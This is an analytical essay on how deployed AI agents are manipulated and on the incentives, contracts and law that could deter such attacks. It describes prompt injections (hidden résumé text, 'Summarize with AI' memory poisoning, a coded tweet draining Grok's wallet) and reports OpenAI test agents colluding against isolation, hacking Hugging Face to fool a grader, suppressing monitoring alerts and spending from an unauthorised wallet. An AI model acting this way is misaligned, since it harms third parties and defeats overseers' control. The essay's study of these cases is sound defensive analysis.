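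Hours of a skilled reporter's time are worth more than a refrigerator of snacks, so this attack would have been unprofitable for a thief. But a language model could send 140 messages for $1.40, at a cent each, so the labour required may not protect agents for long. On the other hand, the trial probably makes current agents look weaker than they are. Anthropic and Andon Labs think the long conversations may have overloaded the agent's working memory, and the model had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic offers its users. It was also two or three generations old by late 2026.

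The twenty researchers in *Agents of Chaos*, who came from one laboratory and its collaborators, had similar permission. Four of the six agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, with far more control over their machines than the software allows by default. Besides the email account reset, Shapira and colleagues document cases of agents obeying people other than their owners, disclosing sensitive information and partly losing control of their systems. The study also describes several attacks that failed.

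The researcher who talked the agent into resetting its email worked with the agent's owner on the same study. Normally, that would have been a strong reason not to damage a colleague's account, but the invitation to attack the agent removed that reason even though the two still worked together. We can therefore learn from these breaches how an agent responds to attack, but almost nothing about how often colleagues would attack it unprompted.

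### Agents that traded for colleagues

Anthropic's staff behaved differently when the company asked them to trade with each other. In December 2025, 69 employees each had a Claude agent buy and sell personal belongings for them in an office marketplace. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. The employees then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was about 4, the midpoint.

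We would expect this outcome if people stay honest when others know who they are and they will deal with each other again. A seller who had described a broken bicycle as new would have had to hand it to a colleague in person. One participant told Claude that because the buyers would be coworkers, it was important to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". But another told it to start with very low offers, so not everyone seems to have shared that concern.

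The trial is still weak evidence that incentives kept the market honest, because its conditions made honest dealing likely even among strangers. Participants instructed their agents in an interview that took less than ten minutes and could not intervene once trading began, so they could not spot someone else's gullible agent and exploit it. All the agents were versions of Claude, no one had asked them to cheat, and Anthropic says that it didn't make the market "especially competitive or adversarial". Participants also received $100 each to spend, so a bad deal cost them little of their own money.

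Project Deal gives better evidence about losses that nobody notices. Alongside the real market, Anthropic ran three simulated ones with the same people and goods. In two of them, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

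Participants barely noticed the difference, giving deals made by the two models almost identical fairness scores of 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 who had one model in one mixed market and the other model in another, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Hard bargaining isn't manipulation, but a counterparty who used false claims to get a few dollars out of an agent would be equally hard to spot.

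### A shop and a café open to anyone

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses where most customers are strangers. One is Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique managed by an agent called Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, a shop employee said the backers would pay the rent and running costs for three years, so the agent has time to learn without having to make money.

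Customers pick up a phone to buy something from Luna or ask about it, while human staff look after the shop. One visitor told Axios that he had tried to "gaslight" the agent. He asked how it set prices and haggled over a $75 hoodie, but Luna wouldn't reveal its margins or lower the price. This result is more encouraging than any from the office trials, but the visitor was joking, and even an agent that gives in half the time could have resisted him.

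Most of the shop's problems have come from mistakes the AI agent made without anyone tricking it. KTVU mentions muddled staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. Two weeks after the opening, The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) described the business as "limping along".

Luna was also slow to act against someone it knew well. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the lateness policy it had written. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that Luna had given repeated warnings and that people reviewed and carried out the dismissal. The case tests deterrence, although lateness isn't manipulation. The employee was identifiable, the offence was easy to record and a serious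 penalty was available, yet Luna gave only warnings for most of the shifts. It might be similarly slow to penalise a dishonest supplier or customer.

At the Stockholm café, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, gives orders to human baristas through Slack. In less than a month, the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to Associated Press figures cited by Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Andon Labs hoped that most of the spending was on setup.

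Mona contributed to the problem by ordering too much bread on some days and forgetting to order any in time on others. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff put the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf where customers could see them. An Andon Labs employee explained that Mona forgot placing an order once it dropped out of the model's working memory.

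Things have not improved much since. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days in November, and that on many days running the AI cost as much as or more than the café's revenue. An agent like this fails the deployment rule even if every customer is honest, because B is already negative.

Mona also caused trouble for people who had never agreed to take part in the trial. It sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel mistaken orders, and applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen. Willison argues that a person should approve any action by such an agent that affects outsiders. This also makes commercial sense, because suppliers remember troublesome customers, and a café that keeps sending false alarms may lose their goodwill.

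The reported losses at both businesses thus come from poor management and weak sales, with no sign of customers cheating on any scale. This does not show that anonymous customers are safe. At ten sales a day and an attempt rate of 5%, the café would see one attempt every two days, and human baristas would be there to stop it. Customers in a shop also pay before leaving with the goods, which leaves less room for false claims than an online refund does. If a customer did talk an agent into a needless discount, the records might show only a sale.

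### Comparing the trials

| Trial | Identity of counterparties | Penalty for cheating | Invitation to attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Named colleagues | None reported | Tolerated and useful | Discounts and free goods; shop lost money |
| Project Vend, phase two | Named colleagues | None reported | Treated as useful testing | Few loss-making weeks; tricks still worked |
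| Andon Labs' office machines | Display names, which users could copy | None reported | Welcomed | No meaningful profit; a person stopped the $5 MacBook sale |
| Newsroom | Named journalists | None reported | Yes | More than $1,000 in the red |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Known researchers, some using false identities | None reported | Yes | At least ten significant breaches |
| Project Deal | Colleagues who met in person | Colleagues' disapproval | No | 186 deals, rated fair on average |
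| Andon Market | Mostly strangers; known staff and suppliers | Dismissal for staff | No | One reported attempt to haggle failed; costly mistakes |
| Stockholm café | Mostly strangers | None reported | No | Over-ordering and weak sales |

The table's invitation column explains the pattern of successful manipulation much better than the idea that named counterparties are more dangerous than strangers. Manipulation succeeded in all five trials where people had permission to attack or knew that their employer would welcome it, and the accounts of the other three report no successful manipulation. Knowing someone's name matters only if they face consequences for what they do, and people faced none in the five trials with successful attacks.

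But eight trials can't establish even this. Andon Labs was involved in six of them, so those six share software, practices and often the same kind of customer. The agents ran on different models, sold different things and had different human checks. Reporting also differs, since a newsroom that gets a free PlayStation will write about it, while a shopper who gets $5 off a candle probably won't tell anyone.

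Above all, no trial randomly varied identity or penalties. Project Deal used random assignment, but only for the model. To test whether identity and penalties protect a fragile agent, a deployer would have to offer every customer the same agent, goods and limits, but randomly give some customers guest access and others named accounts that it closes after a proven false claim. The deployer could not invite anyone to attack the agent, and someone would have to read the conversations and check the claims, because the agent's own records would leave out the tricks that worked.

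Such a trial would need a business with many customers. If 5% of guests try to cheat and named accounts cut that by half, the deployer would need about 900 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Stockholm café makes fewer than ten sales a day, so it would take at least six months to serve that many people, even if every customer were new.

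## Case reports of agents manipulated by strangers, customers and established firms

Outside planned trials, the attackers in incidents reported since early 2025 have ranged from thieves with throwaway accounts to companies with brands to protect.

### Strangers and agents with wallets

On February 20, 2026, a developer named Nik Pash gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to turn that into $1 million. According to ForkLog, strangers then created a joke token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. Another stranger soon wrote that an uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, a small sum in the cryptocurrency Solana, for treatment. The agent sent its entire holding of the joke token, worth about $250,000 by ForkLog's estimate.

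Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values the transfer at about $442,000, but adds that the recipient sold some of the tokens for only about $40,000. As with stolen bank passwords, the hard part was turning the tokens into money. Observers blame the size of the transfer on a decimal or interface error, so although the sob story explains why the agent gave anything, most of the loss was probably due to a mistake.

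In May 2026, an anonymous attacker who later lost that anonymity stole cryptocurrency from the wallet of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The wallet came from Bankr, a service that gives one to every account on the social network X that interacts with it. The attacker posted a coded message, Grok decoded it in a public reply, and Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order to pay. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts the loss at $155,000 to $200,000. The attacker sold the tokens and deleted the X profile within minutes, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

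About 80% of the money was returned. A group speaking for the token's community says that the attacker offered to return it only after the community had obtained his personal details. If so, being able to identify him was important to recovering the money. But the remaining 20% was still in dispute when BeInCrypto reported the case. That share was worth about $35,000, based on the tokens' value of $174,000 when Bankr sent them. If thieves expect to keep a fifth of what they take even when caught, the risk of being identified does little to deter them.

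An earlier version of Bankr's bot had ignored replies from Grok, but the developers left that rule out when they rewrote the software. They added a stricter one after the theft. On May 19, two weeks later, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 of its wallets and promised to repay everyone. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* quotes Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, who thought the attacker had again exploited the link between Grok and Bankr's bot. Xian traced three addresses holding $440,000 to the attacker. Two thefts aren't enough to prove that publicity from the first led to the second, but r would behave this way if a successful trick attracted imitators.

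Some attackers don't need an account. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency. Google's search of the open web, published in April, had found mostly pranks. A thief who takes cryptocurrency doesn't need to find a money mule, because nobody can reverse the payment.

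### A customer who paid a deposit

In February 2026, the owner of a small British business asked for legal advice on Reddit, a discussion site. A customer had spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to invent a discount and then raise it, until the chatbot produced a code for 80% off. The checkout rejected the code. The customer therefore paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, recounts that the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. (The story rests on the owner's anonymous post, so only one side has told it.)

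The customer had paid a deposit on a large order and so was presumably easy to identify, but risked nothing by being identified. If £8,000 was the full price, an hour's work would have earned a £6,400 discount, and the worst outcome was getting the deposit back. The customer may even have seen the exchange as hard bargaining.

The checkout protected the shop because it recognized only genuine codes. According to the owner, the chatbot had answered questions outside working hours for more than six months without trouble before this customer's attempt. The legal question of whether a shop has to honour such a promise comes later.

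### Applicants who put their names on the attempt

Job applicants can hardly be anonymous, because a résumé needs a name and contact details. Yet many hide instructions in their résumés for AI screeners to rate them highly, usually in white letters on a white background. People Matters describes an application for a job in legal work and compliance that contained about 1,500 characters of such text.

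In the most careful count, Duke University and its partners found hidden instructions in at least 1% of about 200,000 résumés sent to a hiring platform (Kingery, 2026, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*). Entrepreneur reports other counts by the staffing firm ManpowerGroup and the hiring platform Greenhouse, and Fortune (2025) covers a Greenhouse survey.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share |
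|---|---|---|
| Duke University and partners | Résumés with hidden instructions for AI | At least 1% |
| Greenhouse | Résumés with white text, first half of 2025 | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup | AI-scanned résumés with hidden text | About 10% |
| Greenhouse survey | US job seekers who admit using hidden prompts | 41% |

The survey and the counts can be partly reconciled. If each person who admitted hiding prompts had done so in one out of 41 applications, hidden text would appear in 1% of applications. Detectors also miss some hidden text. Hidden text may include lists of keywords as well as instructions, which could help explain ManpowerGroup's higher figure.

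Even 1% is ten times the attempt rate assumed for known customers in the deployment rule's example. Suppose a wasted interview costs an employer $100, half of all hidden instructions work, and the screener saves $1 of a recruiter's time per résumé. The expected loss is 50 cents per résumé at r = 1%, so the screener is worth using, but at r = 10% the loss rises to $5, which is more than the screener saves.

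Having to give their names deters so few applicants from using hidden text because the usual penalty is rejection, and most applications are rejected anyway. Natalie Park, a recruiter at the e-commerce company Commercetools, rejects candidates over hidden text almost every week, according to an article in The Star (2025). Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, added a line calling himself exceptionally well qualified and received five interview invitations within days. At least one recruiter found the line and rejected him. Razak might have got some of those interviews without it, but he probably still thought adding it was worthwhile.

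Suppose an applicant has a 5% chance of an interview, which hidden text raises to 10% if nobody notices it. Hiding text is worth trying unless the employer catches at least half of those who do it. For an applicant whose chance would rise from 50% to 60%, it stops being worthwhile once the employer catches one in six. The weakest candidates are therefore the hardest to deter, and they are the ones a screener is meant to filter out. Employers could increase the penalty by sharing the names of applicants they catch, but a lasting record for one line of white text seems harsh when the rules are so unclear.

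Recruiters have no settled view of applicants who hide instructions for AI recruitment systems. Louis Taylor of the British firm SPG Resourcing phoned an applicant after finding a hidden instruction and got "a bit of an apology, a bit of a laugh." HRreview's *Jobseekers use hidden AI prompts to trick recruitment systems* reports that Taylor told a newspaper some managers admire the trick and others think it deceitful. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told The Independent that very few companies have policies on how applicants or recruiters may use AI.

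Some academics have hidden similar instructions in their papers, in case a reviewer has an AI model read the paper. They seem to have more to lose than a job applicant, since their colleagues form a small community and anyone can search a published paper for white text years later.

### Established firms that plant instructions

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to make assistants favour the company that wrote them (Microsoft, 2026). All 31 were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and had customers, brands and years of future business at stake. They worked in health, finance, law and other fields, and one sold security products.

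The method uses a button labelled "Summarize with AI", usually on a company's web page. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already typed in, which is to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. If the assistant keeps a memory and follows the instruction, it may recommend the company weeks later. The user is the deployer here, since the assistant works for the user, who is harmed by bad advice.

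This is the strongest evidence against relying on reputation, because these firms had reputations to lose, which is supposed to keep a counterparty honest. The café's condition explains why it didn't. p is tiny because a user who gets a slightly slanted recommendation has no reason to suspect it, let alone trace it to a button clicked last month. Even after Microsoft detected the practice, it didn't name the companies, so their customers couldn't punish them.

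The gains also come from many people who each lose very little. Suppose a firm makes an extra $50,000 by taking $5 from each of 10,000 users. No user will investigate a $5 loss. If the firm's future business is worth $10 million and it would lose 2% of that if the practice became public, exposure would cost it $200,000. Planting the instruction is therefore profitable if the chance of exposure is below 25%.

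That 2% depends on how angry customers would be, and so far few people seem to regard the practice as cheating. Developers openly offer software for it as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". (SEO, or search engine optimization, means designing a website to rank higher in search results.) CSO Online's *Companies are using ‘Summarize with AI’ to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) calls the technique sneaky but currently legal. If customers came to see it as fraud and a fifth of the business were at risk, a 2.5% chance of exposure would be enough to deter the firm. But the person deciding may be a marketing employee whose bonus depends on web traffic and who has much less to lose than the firm.

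Microsoft counted attempts, and it's unclear how many worked. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It found only thirty-one companies, although a study of email links would miss most buttons on websites. The findings also don't show that these firms would send a forged invoice, which is clearly a crime and leaves the victim with a visible loss. Deployers can probably still rely on a firm's concern for its reputation to prevent conspicuous fraud, but not a small bias that nobody will notice.

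Strangers can also exploit the trust that a company plants for itself. Microsoft warns that many of these sites carry public comments, and that an assistant told to trust a site may trust its comments as well. A deployer can reduce both risks by requiring the user's approval before links or documents can write to an agent's memory. Microsoft also published search queries that firms can use to look for such links in their own email, which is an inexpensive way to raise p.

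### When a known firm's own agents attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had manipulated the agents into the attack, but the case matters because a deployer might trust a supplier's agent based on the supplier's reputation.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents taking a hacking test had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that graded them. The investigators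 think the agents attacked mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

OpenAI had strong reasons to prevent this, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and could be held legally accountable. Fifteen states demanded answers in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. California sued on November 16. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it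 out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

None of this pressure could affect the agents during the attack. They were trying to get a passing score, and many of their runs ended on July 12, four months before California went to court. The firm's incentives restrain its agents only as far as it can watch and control them. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't notice the break-in until well after others had contained it. California's complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts.

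In response to the pressure, OpenAI said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, which may make later agents safer. A deployer that deals with a large supplier's agent can therefore claim compensation from the supplier, which also has good reason to fix faults. The deployer should still limit what the agent can reach, as it would for an agent with an unknown owner. Most suppliers' agents will be less dangerous than the ones in this case, which were taking a test of hacking skill that included some tasks nobody could solve honestly.

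### Why the cases can't give an attempt rate

These incidents don't show how often agents are manipulated, because nobody publishes how many agents of any of these kinds are in use. Ten published incidents would be alarming among 1,000 agents but reassuring among ten million. The incidents that become public are also unrepresentative. Cryptocurrency thefts are prominent partly because anyone can see the transfers on a blockchain. The British chatbot made the news when it offered 80% off a large order, while its months of ordinary service went unreported.

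Firms also have reasons to keep quiet, and they control much of the evidence. On June 26, an OpenAI agent paid for testing an app from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens were worth almost nothing. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported the case sixteen weeks later, after OpenAI had disclosed it. California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically, The Decoder reports. But METR's investigators acknowledged that they worried publishing their findings might discourage firms from inviting outsiders in again. This worry influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

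Public databases of incidents have the same gaps and add errors. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that builds its entries from press articles and summarizes them with AI. Its summary in *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) mentions over 50 companies, but Microsoft had counted 50 prompts from 31 companies. The monitor also lists the newsroom trial as an incident, in *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*, although the journalists had permission to attack. An estimate of how often customers cheat agents, if based on a count of entries, would include people who weren't really cheating.

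The résumé studies are more useful because they searched a known number of documents, whether or not anything had gone wrong. A deployer can do the same with its own records. If a person reads 300 randomly chosen conversations, checks customers' claims against other records and finds no attempt at manipulation, then very likely fewer than 1% of all conversations contain one, provided that the person would recognize an attempt.

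## Whom deployers let agents deal with, and what contracts and payment rules add

Few firms publish how often people try to cheat their AI agents, but some have told researchers who uses those agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey answers about 86 deployed systems, collected between April and November 2025.

### Who uses agents at work

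Of the 67 systems whose developers identified their main users, 52% mainly served employees of the same firm, 40% outside customers and 8% other software. In the interviews, teams said they deploy internally first to reduce reliability and security risks, because mistakes there have milder consequences and people are more available to catch them.

These percentages are rough. They are based on 35 internal systems and 27 customer-facing ones. That gap could easily be chance, and many respondents probably came from the researchers' own professional networks. The percentages also count systems rather than conversations. About a quarter of the surveyed agents serve between tens of thousands and more than a million users a day. One agent with a million users may hold more conversations than a thousand agents with a few hundred users each, so most conversations may involve outsiders even if most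 agents serve employees.

Outsiders may also reach an agent that only employees use if it reads what customers write. This could apply to one interviewed team's agent, which helps sales staff with customer care.

Pan and colleagues found that teams currently put quality and correctness ahead of security, and rely on the design of the whole system to keep agents secure. One agent writes bug reports for engineers but can't change the software it examines. Another has only the permissions of the person using it, so an employee who tricks it should gain nothing they couldn't already get. Among the surveyed systems, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Customer-facing agents work under especially tight restrictions, such as fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval at critical steps. These measures mostly reduce L, the loss from a successful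 attack, which matters because 69% of the agents retrieve confidential data.

### Why firms may start with employees

An employee usually has much more to lose than a customer by tricking a firm's agent. If a job is worth $20,000 more to an employee than their next best one, a 1% chance of losing it costs them $200 on average, which is more than the café's whole account with the wholesaler is worth. The repeated-dealing condition therefore predicts that firms will let agents deal with employees first.

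But the teams said they started with employees to keep losses smaller and oversight closer, and those reasons alone would explain the choice. Pan and colleagues don't report any team saying that its employees had good reason to behave. The team that limited its agent to each user's own permissions apparently didn't want to rely on users' good behaviour. To separate the explanations, a survey would have to ask whether firms give an agent more authority when its users are easier to identify and punish but the stakes and oversight are the same.

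Agents have also spread since the survey ended. The British retailer John Lewis said in September 2026 that 2.5% of searches came from AI agents, up from 0.3% a year earlier. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk decision-makers at UK online retailers. Merchants believed that agents were already buying on their sites, and most were preparing for this, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed. Both findings concern agents that customers bring to a shop, so we can't tell from them whether firms now let more outsiders talk to the firms' own agents.

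### Banks that accept the customer but not the agent

Banks, in turn, must decide whether to deal with agents that their customers deploy. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that three of the largest US banks had restricted such agents by October. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, though customers can still give certain providers read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorize, and it wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase says it will block outside agents until it has built its own tools to protect customers.

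These banks have verified each customer's identity, and many customers have been with them for decades. But a stranger can hijack even a good customer's agent, so it seems right for the banks to treat the agent as a separate counterparty and refuse to deal with it while keeping the customer.

The banks also have a commercial reason to restrict agents, which could move customers' idle money into accounts that pay more interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, according to a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. The restrictions are therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the banks think agents are, although Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed them.

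US law may let other businesses turn agents away too. CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, describes a March federal court order against the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's shopping agent had logged in to Amazon accounts at their owners' request. The court temporarily blocked the agent because Amazon had not agreed to give it access. By June, the case was before an appeals court.

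### What a penalty adds to the calculation

A deployer that does accept a counterparty can use a contract to make cheating more expensive. If the contract makes a proven cheat pay a penalty on top of losing future business, an attempt doesn't pay when

s × g ≤ p × (continuation value + penalty)

In the running example, the threat of losing $180 of future business is too weak at p = 0.4 to deter a false claim worth $100. A penalty of $70 makes up the difference, since 0.4 × ($180 + $70) = $100.

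Penalties also work where repeated dealing fails. A café that is about to close has no future business to lose, but a penalty of $250 would still deter it at p = 0.4. In the original example, no level of detection could deter an attempt at a $2,000 prize, but a penalty of about $1,490 is enough at p = 0.6.

The penalty has to grow as detection gets worse. If the wholesaler catches only one attempt in ten and the café has no future business at stake, the penalty has to be $1,000, five times the refund. US courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is unreasonably large compared with the expected or actual loss, and English courts refuse if it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. A deployer with weak detection may therefore be unable to write an enforceable penalty large enough to deter such attempts. It can still sue for fraud, and some US courts add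 punitive damages, but few firms would sue over a single coffee delivery.

A contract can also settle what counts as cheating. Many of the job applicants and companies that hid instructions for AI systems seem not to have thought they were doing anything wrong. A supplier's contract can include a warranty, which is a binding promise that its documents contain no hidden instructions to software and that its claims about deliveries are true. The deployer then only has to show that the promise was false and doesn't have to prove that the supplier meant to deceive anyone, which is often the hardest part of a fraud case.

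### Bonds, holds, audits and insurance

The table shows how different terms affect the café at p = 0.4.

| Contract term | Expected gain from cheating | Expected loss | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $72 | No |
| $100 penalty, always collected | $100 | $112 | Yes |
| $100 penalty, collected half the time | $100 | $92 | No |
| $100 bond | $100 | $112 | Yes |
| Refund held until the wholesaler has checked the claim | $60 | $72 | Yes |
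| Audit of one claim in three | $100 | $108 | Yes |
| Refund cap of $100 | $50 | $72 | Yes |
| Insurance for the wholesaler | $100 | $72 | No |

A bond works like a penalty that the wholesaler always collects, because the wholesaler or a third party already holds the money. Blockchain systems require stakes that work the same way. A business customer can also buy a surety bond, in which an insurer or bank promises to pay if the customer cheats. The issuer then recovers the money from the customer. Because the issuer has good reason to investigate applicants first, the deployer also gets some screening.

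The wholesaler can hold each refund itself while it checks the claim, instead of having a third party hold the money in escrow. A cheat it catches then never receives the money, so the expected gain from cheating falls from $100 to $60. Honest customers, however, wait longer for their refunds. For large payments to a new supplier, a few days' delay may be a small drawback compared with the risk.

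An audit right lets the deployer inspect records it couldn't otherwise see, such as the café's stock book. If an audit always reveals a false claim, checking one claim in three at random raises p from 0.4 to 0.6. If each audit costs $30, this averages $10 per claim. The wholesaler could audit large claims more often and rarely audit small ones.

A cap on the agent's authority works best when software enforces it. The contract should also state the cap, so that a customer can't later insist that the agent had the power to promise more. The wholesaler needs a monthly limit on each account as well as a limit on each refund, because a customer can split one large claim into several small ones.

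Insurance compensates the wholesaler but gives the café no more reason to be honest, and it can make the wholesaler less careful. It improves safety if the insurer requires precautions, such as calling a known number before changing a supplier's bank details, or charges less to firms that take them. Coverage also depends on the policy's wording. US appeals courts have disagreed about whether ordinary computer-fraud insurance covers a firm whose employee pays because of a fake email. In 2016 one ruled against Apache, an energy company, and in 2018 another ruled for Medidata, a software company. A deployer should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a payment by a deceived agent.

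### Cheats who can't be found or can't pay

A penalty deters people only if they expect to pay it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who can't pay in full for the harm they cause treat their liability as if it stopped at the value of their assets, so they take too little care and do too many risky things.

Suppose a company with $300 in the bank signs a contract with a $5,000 penalty. It can pay at most $300, and that would still be true if the penalty were $50,000. If it has no future business to protect and the deployer can find it only half the time, it loses an average of $150 when its cheating is detected. With a detection probability of p = 0.6, its expected loss is $90, which won't deter an attempt worth $1,000.

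Contracts therefore add most where the counterparty was already fairly safe to deal with. An established supplier with a warehouse and a bank account can pay a penalty, and it also has future business to lose. A contract gives little protection against a stranger with a throwaway account, who can accept any terms because nobody will collect the penalty.

Shavell also found that people who can't pay in full for the harm they cause have less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the coverage would protect only their victims. Requiring them to buy it can help if insurers can observe how careful they are. But liability insurance normally excludes deliberate fraud, so it protects a deployer better against a supplier's carelessly secured agent than against a supplier who steals. A deployer needs money from the supplier in advance to protect itself against theft.

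### Whether a tricked agent's promise binds its deployer

An AI agent can't be a party to a contract. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which draws on an analysis by Gamma Law, explains that under US law software can't own property, take on obligations or bear liability, so a person or an organization has to be responsible. CPI reports a similar view from Frankfurt Kurnit, which expects courts to ask whether the firm that deployed an agent authorized the agent's actions.

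US law on electronic transactions makes it hard for a deployer to escape a deal just because software made it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. It also lets a person form a contract with an electronic agent. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

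When a person acting for a firm exceeds their instructions, the firm is usually still bound if its own conduct led the counterparty to reasonably believe the person had authority. A shop that puts an AI sales agent on its website and lets it quote prices has given customers some reason to rely on those prices. The shop can reduce the risk of being bound by the agent's quotes by saying clearly that only the checkout can confirm a discount.

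Such a notice may not be enough if the agent contradicts it. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, but another page on the airline's site said he couldn't. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. But Moffatt was honest, and the chatbot was an older system that made a mistake on its own, so the decision doesn't protect customers who cause the mistake themselves.

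The later rulings that CPI describes don't settle that question either. One court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of personnel software, on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. The order against Perplexity concerned access to accounts. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI itself caused the harm. If someone tricks an agent into injuring a third party, the deployer therefore can't blame the software, though it can presumably still blame the person who tricked the agent.

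Older rules on mistake and fraud give a deployer better defences against a cheat. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, a 1939 English case, a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound when it meant a price per skin. The buyer couldn't hold the seller to the bargain, because anyone in the trade would have recognized the error. US law lets a party cancel some contracts based on a mistake if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

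When two programs trade with each other, there may be no person who knew at the time that the trade rested on a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, automated systems exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a fault. The majority examined what the programmer knew and intended when writing the software, and upheld the trades because the programmer hadn't knowingly taken advantage of a mistake. By that reasoning, someone who types a false story into a chat window is in a weaker position than B2C2 was, because they know what they are doing. Someone whose agent came up with the false story without instructions might be in a stronger position.

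Fraud is usually a defence too, because a side persuaded to make a contract by a false statement can normally cancel it. English criminal law has already dealt with the argument that a machine cannot be deceived. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a false statement submitted to a system can count as fraud even if no person reads it.

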